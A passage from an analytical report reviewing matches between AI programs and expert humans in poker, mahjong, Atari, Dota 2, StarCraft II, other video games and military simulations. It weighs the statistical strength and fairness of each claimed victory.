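The opponents were about as strong as any available. In February 2015, Polk ranked himself first, Kim second and Li third, and other players also put Polk at the top of their lists.

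### DeepStack

Claudico's solver for the last round assumed that the opponent had followed Claudico's own precomputed strategy up to that point, which real opponents don't do. DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, removed the need for this assumption and solved part of the game at every turn:

1. DeepStack keeps a probability for each hand it could hold, given how it has played so far. For each hand the opponent could hold, it keeps a limit on what that hand should be worth.
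2. When it has to act, it runs CFR on the next part of the game to find a strategy that respects those limits.
3. Where the lookahead stops, a neural network estimates the value of every possible hand.
4. DeepStack acts, updates its two lists and discards the strategy.

The network's input includes the probabilities of both players' hands, so its estimates can change with the players' strategies. This avoids the problem in the rock-paper-scissors example. The developers trained the networks on millions of randomly generated poker situations, without any human games. DeepStack considered only a few sizes for its own bets, so it could solve each situation in under five seconds on one graphics card.

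The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack online in November and December 2016. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, and the top three finishers won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Only 11 completed their matches, one of them late. Over all 44,852 hands, DeepStack won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 486 after an adjustment for luck.

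These opponents were weaker than Claudico's. They had described themselves as professionals when they registered, but Brown and Sandholm (2017) point out in their paper on the rival program Libratus that these players did not specialise in heads-up play. The results support this criticism. Two of the 11 finishers lost about 1,000 mbb after the luck adjustment, so they would have done better by folding every hand. Only three players could win prizes, so those who fell behind also had little reason to keep trying.

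Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against a program that looks for simple ways to exploit an opponent. That program beat four older ones by more than 3,000 mbb but lost to DeepStack by at least 350 mbb. This is encouraging, though a more sophisticated attack might still succeed, as one did against KataGo.

### How luck hides skill

Before the luck adjustment, DeepStack's margin was 492 mbb, give or take 220 at the 95% level. A 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error was 220 / 1.96 ≈ 112 mbb. The standard error of an average over n hands is s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of a single hand. This gives

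s ≈ 112 × √44,852 ≈ 23,800 mbb

or about 24 big blinds. Luck in a single hand is therefore nearly 500 times as large as a 50 mbb edge.

At this level of luck, a 3,000-hand match has a standard error of about 430 mbb. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 50 mbb would take about 870,000 hands, or more than two years for a human playing 1,000 hands a day.

DeepStack's developers used a statistical method called AIVAT to remove much of the luck from the results. When a card is dealt, AIVAT estimates how much better or worse it is for the program than the average card, then subtracts the difference from the result. Suppose a card has a 20% chance of making the program's position worth 10 big blinds and an 80% chance of making it worth −1. The average is 1.2. If the good card comes and the program eventually wins 12 big blinds, AIVAT subtracts 8.8 for luck and records a win of 3.2. The corrections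 average out to zero, so even poor estimates don't favour either side. AIVAT makes similar corrections for the program's own random choices.

The adjustment cut DeepStack's margin of error from 220 to 40 mbb. Getting the same precision from unadjusted results would have taken about 30 times as many hands, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many hands.

The adjustment also changed who appeared to win. Martin Sturc, the best of the 11 players who finished, won 515 mbb in chips but lost an estimated 70 mbb after adjustment. DeepStack led eight of the 11 on raw chips and all 11 on adjusted scores, though its lead over Sturc was not significant. The players knew from the start that adjusted scores would decide the prizes, so the completed matches count as 11 wins in 11 series.

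### Libratus

Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, had a precomputed strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. It normally followed the blueprint in the first two betting rounds, then computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand during play.

Solving only the end of a hand is risky because the opponent may have reached it in an unexpected way. Libratus mostly dealt with this by solving a modified game in which the opponent, with each possible hand, can either play on or take a payment equal to that hand's estimated value under the blueprint. The opponent will play on with any hand that earns more than this payment against the new strategy, so the solver looks for a strategy that prevents such gains. If the opponent then bet an unexpected amount, Libratus solved the game again with that exact amount. In a small version of poker, a perfect opponent could gain at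 most 119 mbb against this method, compared with 1,465 mbb when the bet was rounded.

Libratus also improved its strategy each night. It identified first-round bet sizes that the humans used often and the blueprint handled poorly, then calculated responses to about three of them. The humans were searching for weaknesses, and their bets helped determine which ones the program fixed.

Solving during play made a large difference. Against the program that won the 2016 computer poker championship, the blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb (±15), while the full system won by 63 mbb (±28).

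In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Kim, Les, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all heads-up specialists. The four players shared $200,000, with $20,000 guaranteed to each and the rest depending on how far they finished ahead of the worst performer. Betting odds had favoured the humans, but Libratus won by 147 mbb and beat each of them individually. The p-value was 0.0002, so luck alone would very rarely produce such a result between equal sides. This calculation treats hands as independent, which is only roughly true because both sides adapted during the match.

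DeepStack's match finished a month earlier, but Libratus has the better claim to be the first program to beat top players at this game. It faced only one of the top three players on Polk's 2015 list, though, because Polk and Li did not play. Crowe reports that after Claudico's loss, Michael Bowling, who later worked on DeepStack, predicted that a computer would beat top players within one to three years. Libratus did so after 20 months.

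### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played the six-player game. Searching to the end of every hand would take too long with that many players, so Pluribus usually stopped early. It then assumed that each remaining player could choose among four ways to finish the hand: the blueprint, or versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. The equivalent in rock-paper-scissors would be letting the opponent switch to paper, so that the search would no longer settle on always playing rock. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices.

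Pluribus played in two experiments, both published in July 2019. In the first, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five humans at a time from a pool of 13 professionals who had each won at least $1 million. The pool included all four of Libratus's opponents. The players shared $50,000, earning between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on their results. Brown and Sandholm's supplementary materials (2019) report that Pluribus won 47.7 mbb after the luck adjustment, with a standard error of 25.0 and a p-value of 0.028.

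Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* said professionals consider these results a decisive margin of victory. The margin was large, but the evidence was weaker than "decisive" suggests. The p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was better than the humans. A two-tailed test would give about 0.056, just missing the usual 95% threshold. Claudico's defeat also narrowly missed that threshold, and Carnegie Mellon called it a tie. The players also finished 13 extra hands that the analysis excluded. Including them would have raised the win rate to 50.9 mbb, so 13 hands could noticeably move an average over 10,000 even after the luck adjustment.

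"Winning" here means that Pluribus made a profit at the table. Five of the 13 humans had higher estimated win rates than Pluribus, but luck affected their results too much for anyone to tell whether any of them was a better player.

In the second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000. The copies played a fixed strategy and did not know who their opponents were, so they could not collude against the human. Pluribus won by 32.7 mbb overall, with a standard error of 14.9 and a p-value of 0.014. Elias lost 40.2 mbb and Ferguson lost 25.2 mbb, though Ferguson's loss was not statistically significant on its own.

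The opponents in both experiments were clearly excellent, but career winnings don't show who the best current players are. Ferguson, for example, won his most famous title, the World Series of Poker Main Event, in 2000.

The table gives the margins from the AI's side, adjusted for luck where an adjusted figure exists.

| Match | Opponents | Hands | AI's margin (mbb) | Series won by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
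| Claudico, 2015 | Team of four specialists | 80,000 | −92 | 0 of 1 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, 11 of whom finished | 44,852 | +486 | 11 of 11 |
| Libratus, 2017 | Team of four specialists | 120,000 | +147 | 1 of 1 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Five at a time from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | +48 | 1 of 1 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, 2019 | Elias and Ferguson, separately | 10,000 | +33 | 2 of 2 |

AI won 15 of these 16 series, but 11 of the 16 come from DeepStack's experiment. If that experiment is counted as one series, AI won five of six. None of the matches was a tournament, so they aren't direct evidence of when AI could win the World Series of Poker, which was the subject of a 2016 survey question.

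### Suphx at mahjong

In Japanese mahjong, four players draw and discard tiles, each trying to complete a winning hand first. On average, a player faces more than 10^48 possible arrangements of the hidden tiles. Players can also interrupt the order of play by claiming a discard, which makes ordinary tree search and counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) impractical.

Microsoft's program Suphx first learned to imitate strong human players. Its network for choosing discards trained on 15 million examples and picked the same tile as the human 76.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning then improved this network over about 2.5 million games, with two additions:

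- **Reward prediction:** A game lasts several rounds, and a leader may sensibly give up a round to protect first place. A separate network predicted the final result after each round, and Suphx learned from the change in that prediction.
- **Oracle guiding:** Training began with a version that could see every tile. The developers gradually hid the extra information until the program used only what a human player could see.

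Tenhou's stable rank, on which Suphx scored higher than top humans, depends on how often a player finishes first (n1), second (n2) and last (n4):

stable rank = (5 × n1 + 2 × n2) / n4 − 2

A player who finished equally often in every place would score 5. Suphx's lead came mostly from finishing last less often, in 18.7% of games compared with 20.5%. With thousands of games on each side, that gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck.

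But Suphx could play only in Tenhou's expert room, open to players ranked 4 dan or higher. The stronger phoenix room did not admit AI. The human figure pools 10-dan players' games in the expert room, where they played only occasionally and may have taken the games less seriously. Suphx therefore got better results than top players against a mixed field, which doesn't show that it would beat them at the same table. A staged match would also have given named experts time to prepare and a reason to look for weaknesses.

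## Video games: Atari, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

AI wins at video games are harder to interpret than wins at Go. Players take turns in board and card games, but most video games run continuously, so a program can win through faster reactions or more precise control without making better decisions. AI developers also sometimes left out parts of a game that their programs couldn't handle.

### Atari: DQN and Agent57

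In February 2015 DeepMind published DQN (deep Q-network), a program that had learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. As Kumaran and Hassabis explain in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), DQN received only the pixels on the screen, the available actions and the score. DeepMind trained it separately on each game but used the same network design and settings for all of them.

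DQN's neural network estimates Q(s,a), the total reward that the program can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards. After each action, the program compares this estimate with a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′,a′)

The reward just received is r, and the maximum covers every action a′ in the new situation s′. The discount γ is 0.99, so later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the network estimates Q = 5 for moving the paddle left in Breakout, a game where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The move earns 1 point, and the best action in the new situation has Q = 6. Training then raises the estimate from 5 toward the target of 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94.

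Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, describe two features that make DQN's training more stable. DQN stores its last million experiences and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are very similar. It also calculates its training targets with an older copy of the network, which it replaces every 10,000 steps, so the targets don't shift each time the network is updated. Training took 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play.

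DQN usually chose the action with the highest Q but sometimes acted at random, which let it discover new tactics. In Breakout, it learned to tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first reward, so random actions were not enough and DQN scored zero.

Researchers compare results across games with the human-normalised score:

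normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0% and DeepMind's human tester scores 100%. In Breakout, random play averaged 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN therefore scored 399.5 points more than random play, while the tester scored 30.1 more, which gives DQN a normalised score of about 1,327%.

By this measure, DQN beat the tester in 23 of the 49 games. DeepMind based the phrase "human-level control" on a looser standard, 75% of the tester's score, which DQN passed in 29 games. The results also depended on where a game started. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that DQN scored 70% at Asterix from the usual start but −0.5%, slightly worse than random play, from positions that humans had reached. The change made much less difference at Breakout.

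In March 2020 DeepMind published Agent57, the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) trained a family of 32 strategies for each game. Some received a large bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, while others were rewarded mostly for the score. A controller favoured the strategies that had recently scored best. It also chose how far ahead to plan, using discount factors from 0.99 (roughly 100 steps) to 0.9999 (roughly 10,000 steps).

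Planning far ahead mattered most in Skiing, where the player learns the penalty for missed gates only at the end of the run. Agent57 beat the human baseline at 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion, about 41 years of play, to do so at Skiing. Its average score there was −4,203, compared with −4,337 for the human and a best possible score of −3,272. Its results varied by about 608 points across six training runs, far more than its 134-point lead, so the claim that it beat humans at all 57 games depends on a near tie in Skiing.

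Agent57 was more consistent than its rivals. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, had a higher mean normalised score (5,662% compared with Agent57's 4,766%), but it beat the human baseline at only 51 games and scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge.

### The weak human baseline

In 2015, DeepMind's tester practised each Atari game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes with the sound off (quoted in Grace, 2020, *Atari early*). Grace still thought Agent57 probably settled a 2016 survey question about AI beating professional game testers.

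Agent57's episodes could last 30 minutes. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that programs never die in some easy games, so their scores grow roughly in proportion to playing time. In such a game, a program could score about six times as much just by playing six times as long.

The human scores also changed between studies. For Ms. Pac-Man, the 2015 figure was 15,693, but Badia and colleagues list 6,952. DQN's score of 2,311 is 13% by the first standard and 30% by the second.

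World records are a much harder standard. Toromanoff and colleagues calculate that the median record has a normalised score of about 4,400%. The table compares Agent57 with the human baseline and with the records listed in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Random play counts as 0% in both comparisons.

| Game | Human baseline | Agent57 | World record | Agent57 relative to baseline | Agent57 relative to record |
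|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 297,638 | 251,916 | 4,310% | 118% |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 790 | 864 | 2,739% | 91% |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 29,660 | 104,159 | 1,730% | 28% |
| Asteroids | 47,389 | 150,855 | 10,506,650 | 322% | 1% |

The records aren't a fair comparison either, because the people who set them played for several hours. But they show that beating the baseline can mean anything from surpassing the best human to reaching about 1% of the record.

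Later programs improved on Agent57. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes one that scored 83,683 at Alien after a billion frames of training, compared with 3,094 for Agent57 after the same amount. In *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), Fan, Zhuang and colleagues report that their program beat 24 world records. Even so, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that no program averaged 80% of the human records. The old baseline is still used, for example in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

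The Atari results add no series to the count because DQN and Agent57 played against the game, not against a human opponent. Researchers compared the agents' scores with human players' scores.

### Dota 2: the one-on-one bot

Dota 2 normally has two teams of five players. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the opposing base. Players earn gold to buy items. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps fight for both sides. Each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

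The AI company OpenAI began with one-on-one Dota 2, where both players used the same hero. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), its bot learned by self-play, without imitating humans or using tree search. It played under standard tournament rules and took about as many actions per minute as an average human.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the matches its bot played that August. On 7 August the bot beat the former professional Blitz (3–0) and the professionals Pajkatt (2–1) and CC&C (3–0). It beat Arteezy 10–0 on 9 August, and on 10 August it beat SumaiL, whom OpenAI considered the best one-on-one player, 6–0. On 11 August it beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on stage at The International, the game's annual world championship.

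SumaiL also played the 9 August version, and OpenAI wrote that he "goes 2–1". This suggests that he won, although OpenAI called the bot undefeated against him in its announcement. This report counts the result as a human win.

OpenAI changed the bot during the week. Pajkatt had won his game by buying an item called a magic wand unusually early, a move the bot had never faced in training. OpenAI added that purchase to the training games, so later opponents couldn't rely on the same trick.

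SumaiL called the bot unbeatable, but OpenAI also let visitors to The International try to beat it by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

- **Leading creeps away:** A player repeatedly lured the bot's creeps into a chase around the map. With dozens of creeps out of position, the bot eventually lost its defensive tower.
- **Buying speed:** Two cheap items made the player faster than the bot at the start, which allowed an early kill. The player then needed only one more to win.
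- **Attacking at once:** A skilled player could kill the bot early by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

The first two methods took little skill. They worked because self-play had rarely or never produced the situations they created, much as KataGo's training had not prepared it for the ring attack.

### How OpenAI Five trained

OpenAI Five, the program for the full team game, also learned by self-play, but on a much larger scale. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that a game lasts about 45 minutes and takes around 20,000 steps, compared with 150 moves in Go. A separate copy of the same network controlled each hero. Training repeated this loop:

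1. Many simulated games ran at once. In 80% of them the newest version played itself, and in the other 20% it played older versions.
2. After roughly every 34 seconds of play, each game sent its data to the training machines.
3. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation made actions more likely if they had led to more reward than expected. It limited the size of each change to keep training stable.
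4. The simulated games loaded the updated network about once a minute.

With a reward only for winning, it would be hard to tell which of 20,000 steps had helped. OpenAI therefore also rewarded heroes for actions such as collecting gold and damaging buildings, and penalised them for dying. It subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, so that anything that helped one team also lowered the other's reward.

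Rewarding heroes individually could make them selfish. OpenAI mixed each hero's own reward ρ with the team's average ρ̄:

reward = (1 − τ) × ρ + τ × ρ̄

The number τ is called team spirit. If one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, the average is 0.2. With τ = 0.5, the hero receives 0.6 and each teammate receives 0.1. A low τ made early training easier because each hero got clearer feedback on its own actions. OpenAI ultimately wanted τ = 1, where heroes share all rewards equally.

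OpenAI trained OpenAI Five from June 2018 to April 2019. During that time, Dota 2's publisher changed the game several times and OpenAI kept extending the program. OpenAI usually modified the existing network and continued training it, because starting again each time would have cost too much. Afterwards, it trained a new network on the final version of the game with about a fifth of the computing power. The new network beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games, so the method could produce a much stronger program than the one that played the world champions.

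### OpenAI Five's matches

In June 2018 OpenAI Five was beating amateur teams, and OpenAI (2018) said it hoped to beat top professionals at The International in August. On 5 August the program won a best-of-three match 2–1 against five very strong players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reported the next day that the program lost the third game after the audience deliberately gave it a poor set of heroes.

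Four days after that match, OpenAI Five lost a private match 2–1 to Team Secret, a leading professional team. It then lost both its games at The International. The first was against paiN Gaming, which OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* describes as one of the world's top 18 teams, and the second against a group of Chinese stars. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* reports that both teams spent some time trapping the bots in positions they couldn't escape.

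The Register (2018) described the two defeats as a 2–0 loss in a best-of-three. They are counted here as two one-game series because the opponents were different.

A rule change may have contributed to the defeats. In earlier matches, each team had several couriers, which carry items from the shop to the heroes. These had been invincible, but at The International each team had a single courier that opponents could kill (The Register, 2018). OpenAI did not switch its training to a single courier until 18 August, four days before the first game.

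On the same day, according to its own record, OpenAI removed "cheating" observations from the program's input. This report counts the win on 5 August, but it should be excluded if those observations included anything hidden from human players.

OpenAI Five won every later series. In private matches, it beat Team Lithium 3–0 in October 2018, SG Esports 4–0 in January 2019 and Alliance 3–0 in February. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a public best-of-three, with games of about 38 and 21 minutes. Berner and colleagues call this the first AI victory over world champions in an esport.

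### Restrictions and fairness in Dota 2

OG and OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2. OpenAI had removed several items that let a player control extra units, and both teams chose from 17 heroes instead of 117. That leaves about 4.9 million ways to pick two opposing teams, compared with about 2 × 10^16 in the full game. Much of what OG knew about the other 100 heroes was therefore useless, while OpenAI Five had trained for months on the reduced version.

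OpenAI Five used fixed scripts for some decisions, including which items to buy and how to use the courier. These scripts were more of a handicap than an advantage because they couldn't adapt to the opponent.

The program also received all its information about the game at every step, while a human has to move the view around the map and click on units to check their details. Berner and colleagues tried to limit this information to facts available to a human. They doubt that receiving it all at once significantly biased the results, but they did not test this by making the program look around as a human does.

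Reaction time was probably less important. OpenAI had slowed the program's reactions from 80 milliseconds to about 200 before The International, and the final version averaged 217 milliseconds. People typically take about 250 milliseconds to respond to something they see, and probably longer during a complicated game.

The OG match is a win under the counting rules because both teams faced the same restrictions, but it doesn't show that OpenAI Five could have beaten OG at ordinary Dota 2.

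### The public Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams. In 3,140 of those wins, the humans had abandoned the game, sometimes before it properly began. Excluding these, the program won 4,075 games and lost 42, a 99% win rate.

Only 29 teams won the 42 games that OpenAI Five lost. Players reported that it helped to avoid large battles, where OpenAI Five was strongest, and to attack undefended buildings in several places at once. Heroes that could turn invisible were useful for this.

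The Arena let thousands of teams look for weaknesses in the program, but it lasted only four days. OpenAI then retired the program, so nobody knows how many teams would have learned to beat it given a few months.

### StarCraft: the Seoul match and AlphaStar

In StarCraft, players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, with most of the enemy's activity hidden. Programs played it poorly for many years. On 31 October 2017 the South Korean professional Song Byung-gu played four of the best programs at Sejong University in Seoul, using the original 1998 game. One was from Facebook, and the others were from Australia, Norway and South Korea. Song beat all four in a total of less than 27 minutes.

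The Norwegian program failed to beat a professional even though it performed 19,000 actions per minute at one point, while professionals manage a few hundred.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, began by imitating humans. The 2019 version trained on about 971,000 games from players in roughly the top 22% of the rankings. The network predicted each action a player took, its target and the delay before the next action, based on what the player could see. Imitation alone placed AlphaStar above 84% of ranked players.

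DeepMind then improved AlphaStar by reinforcement learning. Ordinary self-play can go in circles in a game like StarCraft. A program learns strategy B to beat strategy A, then C to beat B, and meanwhile forgets how to deal with A. DeepMind tried to prevent this with a league containing three kinds of program:

- **Main agents** trained against themselves and past members of the league.
- **Main exploiters** trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents.
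- **League exploiters** looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The league saved earlier copies of its members as opponents, and main agents played the difficult ones more often. An opponent that an agent beat with probability p received a weight of (1 − p)². An opponent beaten half the time had a weight of 0.25 and one beaten 90% of the time had a weight of 0.01, so the agent would play the harder opponent 25 times as often.

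DeepMind also kept using human games during this stage, rewarding AlphaStar for following a variety of human openings so it didn't settle on a single plan. During training, only the part of the network that estimated the chance of winning, not the part that chose actions, received information about the opponent's hidden units.

### AlphaStar's games against professionals

The December 2018 version of AlphaStar used an earlier form of the league and beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. All ten games were on one map, with both sides playing Protoss, one of the game's three races. Playing Protoss was a serious handicap for TLO, who usually played Zerg. Each professional faced a different agent in every game, so they couldn't use what they learned about one agent against the next.

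MaNa beat AlphaStar in the live game on 24 January 2019 by exploiting a mistake it kept making. He flew a few units into its base by transport and withdrew them whenever its army returned to defend. AlphaStar turned its whole army around each time, which gave MaNa time to build a stronger force.

DeepMind defended the December games as fair by citing averages. AlphaStar had made about 280 actions per minute, compared with about 390 for MaNa, and took around 350 milliseconds to react. Critics replied that the averages were misleading because many of a professional's actions are redundant clicks, whereas nearly all of AlphaStar's had a purpose. AlphaStar could also save its actions for bursts in important battles, because DeepMind's limits allowed up to 50 in five seconds, or 600 per minute.

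The critics were right about AlphaStar's bursts of fast commands. In one game against MaNa, it surrounded his army with a large group of units and pulled each one back as soon as it was damaged. A human would struggle to do this across several parts of the map at once. Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar compares less favourably with humans if it isn't allowed to give commands faster than they can.

For the games on the public ladder, DeepMind made several changes in consultation with TLO:

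| Feature | December 2018 | Ladder games, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Action limit over five seconds | About 50 | 22, excluding repeats |
| View | The whole map at once, apart from hidden areas | A camera that AlphaStar had to move |
| Races | Protoss only | All three |
| Opponents | Two named professionals | Anonymous ranked players |

The new action limit was clearly stricter than the old one, though the two may not count commands in exactly the same way. AlphaStar's final ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, all at Grandmaster level. It lost some games with every race. TLO judged that its control was excellent but no better than a human could achieve in theory.

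AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It received exact lists of units instead of having to recognise them on a screen, and its commands always went where it intended. Players disagreed about whether a limit on the number of actions can make a contest fair when one side never misclicks. But AlphaStar reacted slowly to some surprises, because it had to decide in advance when it would next look at the game.

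The ladder games make it hard to attribute AlphaStar's strength mainly to speed, though they could not replace a staged match against the best professionals. In April 2020, Grace considered the survey's StarCraft forecast nearly but not exactly resolved.

### Quake III, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Honor of Kings

DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in teams in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game. They learned from pixels, and each match used a newly generated map. In a tournament with 40 human participants, the agents earned an Elo rating of about 1,600, compared with 1,300 for strong players and 1,050 for average ones. The 300-point lead over strong players corresponds to an expected score of about 85%. Two professional game testers practised for 12 hours against one pair of agents but won only 25% of games. The agents aimed more accurately and reacted faster than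 humans, but they remained ahead after DeepMind reduced both abilities to human levels. The count of series excludes these games because the participants were not ranked professionals.

In January 2017, researchers from MIT and New York University tested a program for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee against ten players ranked between 16th and 70th in the world. It knocked out each player more often than that player knocked it out. The program reacted in about 33 milliseconds, while humans need more than 200, and it read the characters' positions directly from the game's memory. One player found that crouching at the edge of the stage made it stop attacking and eventually fall off the other side. The sessions ranged from 5 to 20 knockouts and seem to have had no agreed length, so the count leaves them out, though including them would add ten wins.

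Honor of Kings is a Chinese mobile game similar to Dota 2. In 2019 a one-on-one program from its publisher, Tencent, beat five professionals in separate best-of-five matches. The program also won 99.8% of 2,100 games against members of the public. In August 2019 Tencent's five-on-five program beat a team of professionals in an exhibition in Kuala Lumpur. A later version, which could play 40 heroes, won 40 of 42 games against professional teams in early 2020 and 97.7% of about 642,000 public games that May. It isn't clear how the 42 games divide into series, so they are treated as separate evidence in the count.

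### The video-game series

The AI's wins come first in each score.

| Date | Game | AI system | Opponent | Score | Series won by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Dota 2, one-on-one | OpenAI's bot | Blitz, Pajkatt, CC&C, Arteezy, SumaiL and Dendi | 26–1 in total | 6 of 6 |
| August 2017 | Dota 2, one-on-one | OpenAI's bot, 9 August version | SumaiL | 1–2 | 0 of 1 |
| October 2017 | StarCraft | Four programs | Song Byung-gu | 0–4 in total | 0 of 4 |
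| August 2018 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | Team including four former professionals | 2–1 | 1 of 1 |
| August 2018 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | Team Secret | 1–2 | 0 of 1 |
| August 2018 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | paiN Gaming and a Chinese team | 0–2 in total | 0 of 2 |
| October 2018 – February 2019 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance | 10–0 in total | 3 of 3 |
| December 2018 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar | TLO and MaNa | 10–0 in total | 2 of 2 |
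| January 2019 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar | MaNa | 0–1 | 0 of 1 |
| April 2019 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OG | 2–0 | 1 of 1 |
| 2019 | Honor of Kings, one-on-one | Tencent's program | Five professionals | Five match wins | 5 of 5 |
| August 2019 | Honor of Kings | Tencent's program | Team of professionals | 1–0 | 1 of 1 |

The table is probably incomplete, because developers often tested their programs against professionals informally. Four of OpenAI Five's eight series were private, including the loss to Team Secret, and other companies may not have disclosed theirs.

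## Simulated air combat and wargames

Military researchers also tested AI against human experts, mostly in simulators. They published much less about these contests than game developers did about Go or StarCraft, so it is often unclear who played, how many times and under what rules.

### ALPHA

ALPHA, a program from the small American company Psibernetix, controls a group of fighter aircraft in AFSIM, a US Air Force combat simulator. The aircraft fight beyond visual range, finding each other by radar and firing missiles from many miles away.

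ALPHA makes its decisions with fuzzy logic, which uses rules stated in words. An ordinary rule might treat an aircraft as close if it is within 20 miles and far otherwise. In fuzzy logic, an aircraft at 18 miles could be 60% close and 40% far, and the rules for both cases apply in those proportions. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) gives the example of a rule that fires a missile if the launch computer's confidence is moderate and the accuracy of the mission's shots has been very high.

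A standard fuzzy system needs a rule for every combination of inputs, which is impossible with ALPHA's 150 or more. Psibernetix therefore split the problem into a tree of small decisions. For example, ALPHA judges how threatened an aircraft is in two steps:

1. It combines the distance to the enemy with both aircraft's altitudes to get an effective range.
2. It combines the effective range with the enemy's direction and rate of turn to get a threat level between 0 and 100%.

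If each input has three labels, such as close, medium and far, a single system with all five original inputs would need 3^5 = 243 rules. The two steps would need 27 each, or 54 in total.

A genetic algorithm then tuned the rules. It generated many random versions of ALPHA, tested each in the simulator, combined the best ones and repeated the process. Versions lost points for time spent under threat, so a safe win scored higher than a narrow one. All of this ran on a $500 desktop computer.

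Ernest and Cohen describe ALPHA's side as handicapped, but it also had an important advantage. The table shows their example mission.

| | ALPHA's side | Opposing side |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4 | 2 |
| Missiles per aircraft | 4 medium-range | 4 long-range, 4 short-range |
| Missiles in total | 16 | 16 |
| Support from a radar aircraft | No | Yes |

The aircraft on both sides performed identically. ALPHA had to find its enemies with simulated sensors, which were noisy and could fail.

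ALPHA's best-known opponent was Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel who could easily beat the Air Force's previous program. According to *Beyond video games*, a University of Cincinnati press release (Reilly, 2016), Lee flew against ALPHA repeatedly in October 2015, never scored a kill and lost every time. The release adds that ALPHA later beat other experts even when its aircraft had worse speed, turning, missiles and sensors. It doesn't mention that ALPHA usually had more aircraft.

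The release also exaggerates ALPHA's speed. It gives a time of under a millisecond for ALPHA to take in all its sensor data and plan for four aircraft, but Ernest and Cohen report 6.5 milliseconds. The time is under a millisecond only if it excludes data handling.

The win over Lee is weak evidence. He helped develop ALPHA's tactics and is a co-author of the paper, so he wasn't an independent opponent. He had served as an air battle manager, an officer who directs fighters using radar, though he had also graduated from the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School and flown in several fighters. The paper doesn't give the number of fights or the number of aircraft on each side, and it leaves formal results to later publications. The count excludes ALPHA for these reasons.

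### Chinese wargame programs

In a wargame, players command units in a simulated battle. China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting* reports that in September 2017 Prophet 1.0, a program developed by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, beat human teams 7–1 at a forum at China's National Defense University. That December, Prophet won 3–1 against what China Brief calls top teams. In April 2018, at an event run by a Chinese rocket research academy, a program called Xiao Yi reportedly won 6–2 against players from the Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University.

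These matches probably took place, because Chinese news outlets and the organisers reported them at the time. But China Brief relies on those reports, and its account omits the players' names, the rules and what information the programs received. The early scenarios were also fairly simple land battles. Xiao Yi's opponents came from research institutions, and the account gives no evidence that they were expert wargamers.

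The scores are also less decisive than they look. Between equally strong sides, a given side has about a 4% chance of winning at least seven of eight games, a 14% chance of winning at least six of eight, and a 31% chance of winning at least three of four. The December result in particular could easily be luck.

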